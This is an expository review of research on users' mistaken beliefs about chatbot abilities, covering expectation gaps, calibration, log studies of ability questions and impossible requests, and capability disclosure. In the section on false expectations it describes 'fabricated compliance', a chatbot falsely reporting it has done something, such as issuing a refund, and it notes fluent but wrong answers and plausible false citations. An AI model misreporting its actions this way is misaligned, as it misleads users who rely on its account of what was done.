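# How mistaken beliefs about chatbot abilities lead users to frustration, abandonment and misplaced reliance, and how disclosure can correct them

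## Why users misjudge what a chatbot can do

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, typed or spoken. Some chatbots handle a few tasks for one organisation, such as tracking a parcel or changing a booking. Others, such as ChatGPT, run on large language models, which are programs that have learned to generate text from enormous amounts of it. People use these for work as different as drafting letters and writing software.

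New users bring a mental model with them, meaning a working idea of what the system can do and how it does it. People carry these models over from one thing to the next. *Mental Models*, a chapter in the design guidebook of Google's People + AI Research group, gives the example of a person who can steer a bicycle and so already knows something about steering a motorcycle. A first-time chatbot user may carry over habits from a search engine, a voice assistant or a human clerk, none of which is a close match. The difference between what the user expects and what the chatbot does is the expectation gap. Users can expect too little as well as too much.

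### What a text box hides

Suppose a traveller wants to move a flight to the next day. The airline's website has buttons for changing a flight, choosing a seat and adding baggage. The traveller can see that the page allows flight changes and, since it has no refund button, that it doesn't give refunds. The airline's chatbot offers a greeting and an empty text box. The traveller can type "move my flight to Tuesday", "refund me" or "can my cat fly with me", but nothing on the screen shows which of these the chatbot can act on.

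The traveller is facing the gulf of execution, the difficulty of working out what a system can do and how to ask for it. The term comes from the 1980s. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes it as a gulf between a person's goals and the way they must be stated to a machine. The paper also describes a gulf of evaluation, the effort of telling from the output whether the machine has met the goal. It contrasts interfaces that work as a visible world, where users act directly on objects, as when they drag a file into a folder, with conversation, where users have only words and the program stands between them and a "hidden world".

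A longer menu would not solve this. Hutchins and colleagues observed that a system designed to be both general and convenient, such as the operating system UNIX, keeps gaining specialised functions until even experts do not know them all. A large language model is an extreme case because it responds to whatever users request, and no list of its functions exists.

Language models, however, have shifted the difficulty towards foreseeing what the model could do with a request, which Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues call the gulf of envisioning in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023). They compare ChatGPT with a calculator, whose functions its maker fixed in advance, and argue that ChatGPT narrows the gulf of execution because it requires no special commands. But users may not know what task to set the model (the "capability gap"), how to instruct it, or what a good result would look like.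 Someone who types "Write a toast for Taylor" gets a generic toast, and may well conclude that the model can write only generic toasts. The account is theoretical, and the researchers apply it to three existing products but do not test it on users. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the account and adds that better models benefit people only as far as people can make use of them.

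Conversation also encourages users to compare a chatbot with a person. In *Direct manipulation*, part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star, an early office computer with a graphical screen, Johnson and Roberts noted that natural-language interfaces encourage users to think of a program as an assistant or coworker rather than a tool. Human conversation partners usually meet a baseline of shared expectations. Chatbots do not reliably do so, according to Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) in *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, so users have to work out how to talk to a chatbot while talking to it. (This was a premise of their 40-person study at Meta, not a result.) One sign that users are working this out is the ability-check question, such as "what can you do?" or "can you change my flight?", so conversation logs can provide evidence of what users do not know.

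Google PAIR warns that a chatbot which calls itself "I" leads people to expect a near-perfect command of language. Today's assistants come close to meeting that expectation, but their fluency can mislead users about whether they have completed a task. A clerk who says fluently that a flight has been changed has usually changed it, so users may believe a chatbot that says the same even when it has changed nothing.

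### What users get wrong

Users can be wrong about which functions exist, how well those functions work, and how the system produces its answers. Microsoft's *Make clear what the system can do* gives the example of a fitness tracker that counts steps but may be unable to track cycling or sleep. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* notes that a tracker may also miscount steps, missing some on stairs and adding some while its wearer sits on a swing. Google PAIR uses automatic photo tagging to illustrate misunderstandings of how a system produces its results. The name suggests that the software recognises people as a person would, so users are surprised when it finds a friend in most pictures but misses the ones that show her from behind.

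Each of these errors can run upward or downward. With the airline's chatbot, they might look like this:

| What the traveller misjudges | Expecting too much | Expecting too little |
|---|---|---|
| Which functions exist | Asks for a refund that the chatbot has no means of paying | Never asks for a new copy of the boarding pass, though the chatbot can send one |
| How well they work | Takes every answer about baggage fees as correct | Ignores correct answers after seeing one mistake |
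| How the chatbot produces answers | Thinks it reads the fee from the airline's records, when it is generating a plausible figure | Thinks it matches keywords to a script, and so never describes an unusual problem in full |

The middle row concerns calibration, the match between how reliable users think a system is and how reliable it is. Poor calibration causes harm through over-reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which means rejecting or not using it when it is right. Counting either kind of error requires knowing which outputs were correct.

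Survey evidence suggests that the public knows roughly what chatbots are for but much less about how they work. The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults in August 2025, and *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyses the data. In the poll, 86% correctly answered that chatbots write and answer questions with text. Asked what happens when a chatbot replies, 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database", 21% chose a script of prewritten responses, and only 28% chose the option scored as correct, that the program guesses which words should come next. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so the lookup view is less wrong than the scoring implies, but the reply is still generated text. Regular users did no better than everyone else (27% chose word prediction and 44% the database), so using a chatbot evidently does not teach people how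 it works. People who think chatbots look up answers in a database may check those answers less often, but the survey did not measure this.

### From expectation to continued use

The expectation confirmation model, which grew out of consumer research around 1980, is the usual explanation for why a wrong expectation matters even if the chatbot performs the same either way. Bhattacherjee (2001) adapted the model to software in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance* and tested it in a survey of online banking customers.

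In the model, a person forms an expectation before using a product, then uses it and forms an impression of how it performed. The person then compares the two. Performance that meets or exceeds the expectation confirms it, while performance that falls short produces what researchers call negative disconfirmation. This result raises or lowers the person's satisfaction, which, together with how useful they now find the product, determines whether they intend to keep using it. Suppose a chatbot handles six requests in ten. The model predicts that a user who expected it to handle four will be more satisfied than one who expected nine.

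Bhattacherjee used "acceptance" to mean first use, as opposed to continued use. In research on chatbot disclosures, it generally means users' stated satisfaction with a system and willingness to use it. The word has this second meaning below.

Newcastle University's *Expectation Confirmation Theory*, a 2026 review by Shukla, Mishra and Dwivedi, lists several gaps in the theory. The theory treats expectations as fairly constant, although they change with knowledge and experience. Most studies of software have asked users about their expectations after use, when their memory of them may already have shifted toward the outcome. Some users also stay dissatisfied even when a product does better than they expected.

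Researchers also disagree about the shape of the relationship. Brown, Venkatesh and Goyal (2014), in *Expectation Confirmation in Information Systems Research*, tested six rival models on 1,113 people at two points in time. The best was an "assimilation-contrast" model, in which people absorb a small gap between expectation and experience into what they already believed and exaggerate a large one. Trust may follow a different pattern. *Understanding the Effect of Expectation Disconfirmation on Trusting Intention in Human-AI Teams*, a conference paper, reports that people's intention to trust an AI teammate fell when it did either worse or better than they expected.

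For designers, the model's largest omission is how to shape expectations. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) point out in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* that it links expectations to satisfaction but offers little guidance on changing them. They turned to older work on attitudes, which identifies three ways people form beliefs about a product: someone tells them, they reason from an understanding of how it works, or they try it. Each suggests a different kind of disclosure.

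An experiment in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) counts against underselling a chatbot to raise satisfaction. Taken at face value, the model of satisfaction implies that this would work: if satisfaction depends on the difference between expectations and experience, a company could simply promise less. In the experiment, each of 162 participants read a page that described one of six GPT or Claude language models accurately, as a stronger model, or as a weaker one. They rated its intelligence before using it to generate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. The ratings were 5.46 out of 7 after the inflated description, 5.33 after the accurate one and 4.79 after the deflated one.

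The model predicts that experience should erase such differences, but three tasks only narrowed the gap. Participants whose chatbots had been undersold gave higher ratings after use, but still rated them below the oversold ones, even though the undersold chatbots were stronger on average. Whether people felt the chatbot had met their expectations predicted how their impressions changed (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on two scales), while the measured quality of their work did not. Participants reported both their impressions and whether their expectations were met in a single session, so their mood could explain part of the link. The experiment also measured impressions rather than continued use, so it cannot show who would have come back the next week.

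### Where false expectations lead

An overestimate can do harm by two routes, and which one it takes depends largely on whether the user notices the failure.

The traveller who asks the airline's chatbot for a refund has made an impossible request, one that assumes an ability the deployed chatbot lacks. If the chatbot misunderstands, or repeats a list of unrelated options, the conversation reaches a breakdown, a point where it stops making progress toward the user's goal. The traveller gets frustrated and may leave. "Abandonment" can mean leaving that conversation before reaching the goal, giving up the product altogether, or using it only for trivial tasks. These are very different losses for the chatbot's operator, and a study of one is weak evidence about the others.

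The other route begins when the chatbot replies that the refund is on its way. This is fabricated compliance, a reply that falsely reports an action the chatbot cannot perform. Nothing breaks down or frustrates the user, and by most measures the conversation looks successful until the money fails to arrive. Wrong answers to ordinary questions can go unnoticed in the same way. Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that people miss them because a user who has typed only a goal, without thinking through how to reach it, has nothing to compare the result with. In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, people who had read the inflated description submitted acronyms about twice as close to the model's own wording as people who had read the deflated one. This hints that they accepted the model's output more readily, but it doesn't show over-reliance, because a joke acronym has no correct answer.

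Underestimation leads to non-use, which is harder to detect because logs don't record requests that users never make. *Trapped by Expectations* (Liu, Karimnazarov and White, 2025) studied how underestimation arises by asking 450 people to work through decision-making tasks with ChatGPT. Participants with long experience of search engines kept to structured, query-like prompts and changed them little, while frequent users of voice assistants tended to give short commands. The paper calls this functional fixedness, the tendency to use a new tool only in the ways an old one allowed. It adds that users may mistake an unclear or incomplete reply for a fixed limit of the system. That belief can persist after the system improves, because users who have stopped asking won't find out that a newer version can do the task.

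### Telling users what they are dealing with

Designers can try to correct these beliefs through two kinds of disclosure. Identity disclosure tells users that the system is an AI. Capability disclosure tells them what it can and cannot do, and how well. Google PAIR asks for both a message that makes it "extremely clear that the product is not a human" and a separate account of the product's limits and capabilities. Identity disclosure is useful because people who mistake a program for a person may reveal more than they otherwise would or rely on it too much. But it does not tell a traveller whether an airline's chatbot can change a flight. In the 2025 survey, only 6% thought that a human in the background writes each answer, so the knowledge most people lack is about capabilities.

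Microsoft's advice on capability disclosure is the most compact. The first two of the 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction in its *HAX Design Library* are to make clear what the system can do and how well it can do it. They correspond to the first two rows of the airline table. Neither is specifically about how the system produces its answers, although Microsoft lists explanations among the techniques for the first guideline. Google PAIR's template for disclosure names the product, states its main benefit and what it cannot yet do, and tells users how they can help improve it. PAIR also advises against promising "AI magic", which sets users up for disappointment.

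Both companies tell designers that unrealistic expectations can lead to disappointment or frustration and then to product abandonment. This is plausible and matches the expectation confirmation model, but the companies only assert it in their guidance. Some findings fit it badly. When ChatGPT fell short of what Liu and colleagues' participants expected, they wrote more detailed and more varied prompts, which is closer to persistence than to abandonment. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that in undergraduates' chat logs, unintended or inconsistent answers and replies in which ChatGPT stated its limitations were associated with less use the following week, but also with a longer time before the student stopped using it. This may be because students who stay longer have more chances to meet a bad answer. Disappointment and abandonment don't always occur together, so a test of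 the companies' claim has to measure them separately.

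## Finding out what new users expect

Before designers can correct users' expectations, they have to find out what those expectations are. It is best to ask people before they have used the chatbot, rather than have them recall their expectations afterwards. Asking again after the first session shows what they learned from using it.

### Asking before and after the first session

Starting with an open interview helps, because a list of tasks would reveal what the chatbot is supposed to do. An interviewer could ask a traveller what they would use an airline's chatbot for and what they wouldn't bother asking it. The second question can bring out requests that would never appear in the chatbot's logs.

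Interviewers should avoid demonstrating the product before asking new users what they expect. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, studied how people use Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, in the Edge browser. Their interviewers first asked Copilot about the weather in London, then about the UV index, to show that it had live information and could remember the conversation. This suited their purpose, but in a study of first expectations it would have revealed two abilities before participants could say whether they expected them.

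After the session, asking users about particular replies reveals more than asking "How do you think it works?". Seymour and colleagues asked why Copilot had included certain information, why it had chosen certain websites, and what it might have returned instead.

Interviews can show which beliefs users hold, but small samples can't show how common those beliefs are. To estimate that, designers can ask a larger group for predicted-success ratings, such as "If 100 travellers asked this chatbot to move a flight to the next day, how many would succeed?" Raux (2023), in *Human learning about AI performance*, registered an experiment in which people predict how likely ChatGPT or another person is to answer a maths question correctly. Participants are paid under a "binarized scoring rule", which gives more accurate predictions a better chance of winning a prize, so people do best by stating what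 they believe. Without such payment, participants may rate the chatbot too generously out of politeness.

The same questions can then be repeated after use. Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, asked people to rate statements such as "I expect it is risky to interact with the chatbot" beforehand and "It is risky to interact with the chatbot" afterwards. The change shows whether the chatbot fell short in the user's eyes. It does not show whether the user's expectation was accurate, which requires a measurement of the chatbot itself. (Kocielnik and colleagues also pretested expectations of their scheduling assistant.)

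### Comparing predictions with performance

Suppose a traveller predicts how often the airline's chatbot will succeed at five tasks. The airline then tests each task 20 times, using requests that real travellers have typed. (Requests written by its own staff would probably succeed too often.)

| Task | Predicted success | Measured success | Error (predicted minus measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a flight to the next day | 90% | 95% | −5 points |
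| Pay a refund | 80% | 0% | +80 points |
| State the correct baggage fee | 95% | 70% | +25 points |
| Send a new copy of the boarding pass | 30% | 95% | −65 points |
| Explain the rules for flying with a cat | 40% | 75% | −35 points |

The average error is (−5 + 80 + 25 − 65 − 35) ÷ 5 = 0, because the positive and negative errors cancel out. The traveller expects 67% of requests to succeed, and 67% do, but the estimates for individual tasks are off by an average of (5 + 80 + 25 + 65 + 35) ÷ 5 = 42 points, which is very poor. A report on users' expectations needs the signed average to show whether someone leans towards optimism or pessimism, the unsigned average to show how far off they are, and the errors for each task.

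The individual errors also suggest what to disclose. This traveller needs to know that the chatbot can send boarding passes but cannot pay refunds. A general warning that it makes mistakes might lower all five predictions, which would make three of them less accurate.

Fourteen successes in 20 tests are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%, so small errors in such a table mean little.

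Users' predictions can correlate with a chatbot's performance and still be poorly calibrated. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants wrote instructions for a chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy. Their predictions correlated with the measured values for all 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, but differed significantly from those values on 11. Participants overestimated desirable traits and underestimated undesirable ones. The researchers measured the traits from activity inside the model rather than from its replies, so the size of the errors depends on how well that activity reflects the chatbot's behaviour.

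### First-time users in 2017

Jain, Kumar and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Informing the Design of Chatbots* (2018), studied 16 people in India who had never used a chatbot. Each tried eight popular bots on Facebook Messenger for a few minutes a day over three days in February 2017. The bots covered travel, shopping, news, weather, a quiz, a video game, opinion polls and small talk. The researchers explained what a chatbot was but not what these eight could do. Participants and bots exchanged 9,968 messages, about two-thirds of them from the bots. The researchers then interviewed each participant for 40 to 60 minutes. They did not ask for predictions beforehand, so their findings about expectations come from what participants said after using the bots.

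Participants expected something close to a human conversation. Most began with "hi" and expected a greeting in return. They also expected bots to understand ordinary sentences and remember earlier ones, even when the bots recognised only keywords. One participant asked the shopping bot for shoes to match a dress chosen the day before and was disappointed with the results. Another asked for shirts that were not red and got red shirts.

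The lowest overall ratings went to the Call of Duty game bot (2.4 out of 5), CNN's news bot (2.5) and Swelly, a polling bot (2.5). Call of Duty continued its scripted story whatever people typed, and one participant tried four different commands to end the conversation, none of which worked. CNN showed old news and failed at simple topic searches. Twelve of the 16 participants said they did not understand Swelly's functions, and eight never realised that they could post their own questions for others to vote on. So even in 2017, some users were overlooking functions that existed as well as asking for ones that didn't.

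Pandorabots' small-talk bot had the highest overall rating, at 3.9. Trivia Blast, a quiz played by pressing buttons, was also among the three best-rated bots, although several participants said it wasn't really a chatbot. Users evidently did not need human-like conversation to be satisfied. Some bots also did better than expected. For example, one participant was pleased that the weather bot understood "umbrella in Seattle".

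The sample limits how far these results generalise. Because the researchers did not pay participants, they recruited enthusiasts, who used Messenger at least every four hours and their devices for ten or more hours a day. All had degrees and worked in technology or finance. Such people probably tolerate more failure than a customer trying to trace a lost parcel, so the study may understate how soon ordinary users would give up. It is less clear whether their expectations were unusually high, because they read technology news daily and could have seen both the publicity and the criticism.

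The amount of use is a poor measure of interest, because the researchers asked participants to spend time with every bot and sent daily reminders. The study is more useful for identifying how expectations go wrong than for estimating how often they do. Some of its examples are also out of date, since today's language models readily handle "not red". But users still can't see which functions a company has connected to its chatbot.

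Zamora's *I'm Sorry, Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2017) covered a larger and more varied group. Its 54 participants, in the United States and India, described their expectations of a chatbot and their experiences with one. Zamora asked how they perceived chatbots, whether they preferred to type or speak, and where a chatbot could be useful to them. Including two countries reduces the risk of mistaking one group's habits for everyone's, but the data are qualitative and, like those of Jain and colleagues, predate ChatGPT.

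### Beliefs about language-model assistants

People who try a new assistant today have usually used another one. The 20 students in the study by Seymour and colleagues knew tools such as ChatGPT or Siri but not Copilot. They thought aloud while using Copilot to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. It ran on GPT-4, so the evidence is older than the 2026 publication date suggests.

Most participants thought of Copilot as a search engine that summarised its results. This was fairly accurate, since Copilot based its answers on a web search and displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho". But they also carried over assumptions from Google, such as that websites might pay to appear in the answers. Some gave as much detail as possible in their requests because they thought this produced detailed answers, while others kept requests short because they thought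 Copilot missed details in long ones. When an answer disappointed them, they often blamed their own wording. None mentioned using Microsoft's guidance on writing requests, and none asked Copilot how it produced its answers.

Participants knew that language models make things up and said they would check anything with real consequences. In practice, seeing citations was often enough to reassure them, and many did not open the links. The researchers found that the citations could be as wrong and as plausible as the answers.

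Degachi and colleagues found more suspicion among 16 regular users of AI search, recruited through personal contacts. Most worked in or studied design or computer science. The participants tried four GPT-4 search prototypes, three of which showed sources, and often opened the links to check the answers. The difference from Seymour's students may come from the tasks, since one of Degachi's was to identify a mushroom, where a mistake could be dangerous. The participants' technical background may also explain it. Because the samples were small and so different, neither study can establish how often the public checks citations.

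General knowledge did not help people understand particular answers, which is the more useful finding for designers. One participant correctly explained that the model calculates which word is likely to come next, but then described it as finding resources in a database. Eleven of the 16 were unclear about how the data, the model and their own request combined to produce a reply. A user who can say that the model predicts the next word may still not know whether it has looked up today's baggage fee.

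### Generalising from one answer to other tasks

Users can't test an assistant on everything, so they see a few answers and guess how well it will answer other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan measured these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their prediction. The 18,972 responses covered 79 kinds of task, from law to arithmetic.

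For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their prediction. They generalised between subjects that seemed related, such as chemistry and metabolism, but not from television trivia to arithmetic. They were also more likely to change their beliefs after a wrong answer than after a right one, with chances of 46% and 32% according to a statistical model trained on the responses.

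Vafa and colleagues then used this statistical model to estimate whether people would rely on eight language models in the right places. They scored each belief as

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the language model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will, and α is the weight on recognising wrong answers. Setting α to 1 represents a user who relies on the model whenever they think it more than 50% likely to be right. Setting it to 99 represents one who demands 99% confidence. For the less cautious user, GPT-4 scored best of the eight (0.569 after the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1). For the more cautious user it scored worst (0.379, against 0.392 for Alpaca, a much smaller model). GPT-4 knew more, but its successes led people to expect correct answers where it would fail. The gap is small, and it rests on simulated beliefs about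 models that are now old. Current models answer most of these test questions correctly, which leaves less room for misplaced confidence on them, but the same error can occur on any task where performance is uneven.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation, which they call human projection. When a person fails an easy question, we reasonably conclude that they are weak in the subject, and when they solve a hard one we conclude that they are strong. People apply the same reasoning to AI, using their own sense of what is easy. In the researchers' model,

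perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI,

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (judging the AI exactly as if it were human). Suppose 10% of people fail a question but the AI fails such questions 60% of the time. With λ at 0.8, a user perceives the difficulty as 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20%. The AI's failure then looks like a blunder on an easy question, and the user marks it down on everything else.

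To test this, the researchers gave 414 school maths problems to the 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It solved 82% of them, and the problems that people found hard were no harder for it. Yet the 911 participants who predicted its performance expected it to do worse on those problems. Their predictions fell by about 0.32 percentage points for every point of human difficulty, half as steeply as another group's predictions of how a person would do.

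Users may also treat ability as a single quantity. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. Asking users for one overall rating of a chatbot is therefore risky, because they will readily give one, and it may hide errors like those in the airline table.

### Where expectations come from

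Advertising is an obvious source of expectations. Mildner, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Voices*, interviewed 27 researchers, practitioners and frequent users of chatbots and voice assistants. One user described advertisements in which everything runs smoothly, which leads viewers to expect the same. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2026) reviews how companies marketed 102 AI agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks for a user, and reports a study in which 31 people attempted representative tasks with two of them, Operator and Manus. The participants were generally impressed, but the agents' abilities did not match their mental models. Neither study isolates the effect of advertising, but experiments that vary a chatbot's description, such as the one by Morabito and colleagues, show that promotional wording can raise expectations.

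Dreyfuss and Raux tested how presenting an AI as human-like affects when people choose to use it. Participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI for easy and hard maths problems. Humans succeeded on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of each, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. For 59 participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers as ChatGPT does, and the instructions described it as an active agent. For another 58, it was an anonymous "black box". After all 60 choices, 34% of the human-like group chose the AI for both kinds of problem and 55% chose the best policy, compared with 15% and 73% of the black-box group. Because the human-like version combined several cues, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

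Earlier assistants can raise or lower expectations. Seymour's students expected Copilot to work like Google. One frequent user in Mildner's study used voice assistants only for simple communication, believing they weren't ready for anything more complicated.

Fluent and plausible answers also affect what users believe, though these studies did not test fluency separately. One of Seymour's participants asked Copilot about the drawbacks of thyme and found that a citation led to a page about a training course, named after the herb, on talking to people in distress. The participant began to wonder whether the answer was true, but still judged it correct because it sounded logical.

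### When users expect too little

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people still overestimate how much AI helps with simple tasks and underestimate how often people use it. The tasks were things like naming another word for "enjoy", where an assistant can save little time because typing the request takes about as long as answering. This is weak evidence about demanding work, where users may expect too little from current assistants.

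There are good reasons to think that many new users underestimate chatbots. Low expectations can persist even after people use a chatbot, as they did in the 2026 experiment by Morabito and colleagues when descriptions understated the chatbot's abilities. Some beliefs that were once reasonable are also now too low because the technology has improved. Participants in the study by Degachi and colleagues thought AI search was unsuitable for mathematical reasoning and for news, the latter because most tools were offline at the time. Today's assistants search the web and solve advanced mathematics.

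A single odd mistake can also put people off a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions and is usually accurate. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had given a useless answer. Some saw understandable mistakes, similar to answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. Others saw mistakes no person would make, similar to answering that question with advice on baby food. A separate group of parents had rated the two sets of answers as equally useless, but trust fell 75% further after the strange ones. When offered a link to either Dewey or parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen the strange mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group (about six people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) went on to use it, so the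 difference in actual use is much less certain than the difference in trust.

The usual ways of recruiting participants make it easy to miss people who underestimate chatbots. Jain and colleagues chose technology enthusiasts, Degachi and colleagues chose people who already searched with AI regularly, and Seymour and colleagues chose students familiar with similar tools. People who expect so little of chatbots that they avoid them were unlikely to take part. A company that wants to know which of its chatbot's abilities people overlook should also interview customers who tried it once and stopped, and those who phoned without trying it. When it asks people to rate how likely the chatbot is to succeed at different tasks, it should include some that the chatbot does well but few people request, like the boarding pass in the airline example.

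## Reading ability questions and impossible requests in conversation logs

Interviews reach a small number of people, who know that a researcher is listening. A chatbot's logs cover everyone who used it, and they record what people wrote while trying to get something done. Two kinds of message in the logs can help researchers find mistaken beliefs. In an ability-check question, a user asks whether the chatbot can do something and is evidently unsure of the answer. In an impossible request, a user asks for something the chatbot can't do, apparently believing that it can.

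An impossible request in a log suggests, but doesn't prove, that the user believed the chatbot could fulfill it. People also type such requests as jokes or tests, or because they have pasted in a list of tasks without checking which ones a chatbot can do.

### New employees and IBM's chatbot

*All Work and No Play?* (Liao, Hussain and colleagues, 2018) studied Chip, an IBM chatbot that answered new employees' questions about things like health benefits and IT support. Chip matched each message to a topic and returned a prewritten answer, or apologised for not understanding. The 337 employees used Chip for five to six weeks and sent it 6,004 messages. The researchers estimated that about 67% of messages got a reasonable reply.

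At an orientation session, the researchers demonstrated a conversation with Chip and explained its functions. Chip also sent reminders twice a week, some of which advertised functions such as finding information about colleagues. Even so, 22.0% of users asked at some point what Chip could do, whether it could do a particular thing, or how it learned. Every user saw the demonstration, so the study can't show how many more would have asked without it.

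These ability checks made up only 1.8% of all messages, or roughly 108 messages from 74 people. Each of those people sent about one and a half, in a trial where the average user sent 18 messages. More than one user in five asked such a question, but an operator who counted only messages might dismiss the questions as too rare to matter.

### Frustration or curiosity

Within a week of the trial's end, Liao and colleagues surveyed users, and 115 replied. Respondents rated, on a seven-point scale, whether Chip had understood their questions, found relevant information and given high-quality answers. The researchers averaged the three ratings and looked for habits in the logs that predicted the average.

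They had many possible predictors and few people. Ordinary regression gives every predictor some weight, and in a small sample many of those weights reflect chance. Lasso regression counters this by choosing the weights β that minimise

sum of squared prediction errors + λ × sum of the absolute values of β.

The second term penalizes every nonzero weight, so a predictor that barely improves the predictions gets a weight of exactly zero. The parameter λ sets the size of the penalty, and the researchers chose it by fitting the model to part of the data and checking its predictions on the rest.

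Ability checking had the largest negative weight, −0.23. Typing "#fail", which users could do to report a bad answer, had the second largest, −0.16. The variables were all standardized, so someone whose share of ability checks was one standard deviation above average had a predicted satisfaction 0.23 standard deviations lower than someone with an average share, other things equal.

Those other things included how well Chip had worked for that person, which would otherwise be the obvious explanation. But this control is rough, because it counts how often Chip's software matched a message to a topic consistently, and two researchers who judged a sample of the resulting replies found about 13% unreasonable. Lasso also gives no significance tests, so it is unclear how much the −0.23 might change in another sample of 115 people.

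Liao and colleagues lean towards frustration as the reason users check Chip's abilities. They saw users ask "what can you do?" after Chip had made an error, and they describe ability checks as implicit complaints. But they also compare the question to opening a program's help page, which a contented newcomer might do too. Ability checks predicted lower ratings of Chip's answers, which favours frustration, since curiosity alone gives users no reason to rate the answers lower. Ability checks didn't predict how much people enjoyed chatting with Chip for fun, whereas questions about its mood and favourite things did.

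Which came first is harder to tell. Someone who found Chip baffling from the start might ask more questions and rate it lower without any particular error setting them off. The measure could also create part of the link, because it divides a person's ability checks by all their messages. One question among five messages counts for ten times as much as one among fifty. A person who asked out of curiosity, got little from Chip and soon left would therefore look like a heavy and dissatisfied asker. (The researchers controlled for the number of messages, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.)

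Message order would help separate these cases, since a question in the first message can't be a reaction to an error. Liao and colleagues mention questions that followed errors but don't count them.

### Ability questions in chats with language models

In *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model*, Okada (2024) found ability questions in both positions. The 45 participants already used chatbots but did not work or study in computing. Between October 2023 and March 2024, they submitted 58 conversations with GPT-3.5 on any subject they liked.

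In 26% of the conversations, the user asked what the system was or what it could do. In 22%, the user made what linguists call a pre-request, checking that something was possible before asking for it. One person asked whether the model knew anything about knitting, waited for a yes, and then asked about intermediate techniques. In 24%, the user made requests that depended on the current time or their location, such as one about traffic on a nearby motorway, but the model had no access to either.

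General questions about the system mostly came early, but some followed a refusal. One user asked for a list of restaurants within a mile, and the model replied that it had no real-time data. The user then asked what counted as real-time data, why the model couldn't send historical data, and finally what it knew most about, and the conversation ended there. Other users responded to a refusal with an easy factual question, such as how many US presidents had resigned, apparently to check that the chatbot worked.

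Okada compared these conversations with 58 from Chatbot Arena, a website where enthusiasts and researchers vote on which of two models gave the better answer. None of the Arena conversations contained a question about the system or a pre-request, and 5% contained a request that depended on time or place. Okada thinks expert users had less need to ask. That is likely, but the Arena conversations were also much shorter, averaging about 2.4 turns compared with 10.4, and people who have come to compare two models have less reason to ask what either can do.

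Other counts are harder to use. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) classified prompts that people had shared on Twitter and found that 2.0% asked about the chatbot's own workings, including its limitations. People share the exchanges that amuse or impress them, so this figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a WhatsApp assistant with 96 users, reports that some users asked whether the assistant understood a language before they switched to it, but gives no rate.

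These figures do not show whether ability questions have become more or less common since 2018, because Liao and colleagues counted messages and users, while Okada counted conversations. Okada's category also includes "who are you?", which the IBM study put under small talk about Chip.

### Requests the assistant could not fulfil

Users who ask an ability question know there is something to find out. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025, revised 2026), O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues looked for users who had assumed the answer without asking.

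The researchers used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its creators gathered the conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to people who agreed to share their chats. The site passed text between users and the model. It had no web access, could not run code or accept files, and kept no memory of earlier conversations. Because this set-up is public, the researchers could tell which requests were impossible.

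They used language models to flag likely cases among the 11,429 English-language conversations that contained Python code. After removing duplicates and conversations partly in other languages, they had 754 that a person had read in full. Of these, 450 contained at least one request that assumed an ability the assistant lacked.

| What the user assumed | Typical request | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
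| The assistant can open web pages | Read the instructions at this link and follow them | 221 |
| It works like a calculator | Find the value of this integral | 85 |
| It can run code | Run this program and see if it works | 84 |
| It can produce images, sound or other non-text output | Draw a graph of this function | 62 |
| It remembers earlier conversations | Repeat what I told you last time | 8 |
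| It can act on the user's own device | Copy the code to my clipboard | 7 |
| It knows about software newer than its training data | Update this code for the latest version | 6 |
| It obeys a command to reset the chat | "clear" | 5 |

The numbers add up to 478 because some conversations fell into more than one category.

The calculator row is the weakest evidence of a mistaken belief. A language model can work out many sums correctly, and the category includes requests as simple as "1+1". The researchers recorded that people treated the model as a calculator, when it was generating an answer by other means. Whether these users were wrong in a way that mattered depends on the sum they entered.

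School assignments make several of the other rows harder to interpret. The researchers thought at least 27% of the requests for images and other non-text output, and 21% of the requests to run code, might come from pasted coursework. A student who pastes an assignment ending "attach a screenshot" may never have considered whether the assistant can take one.

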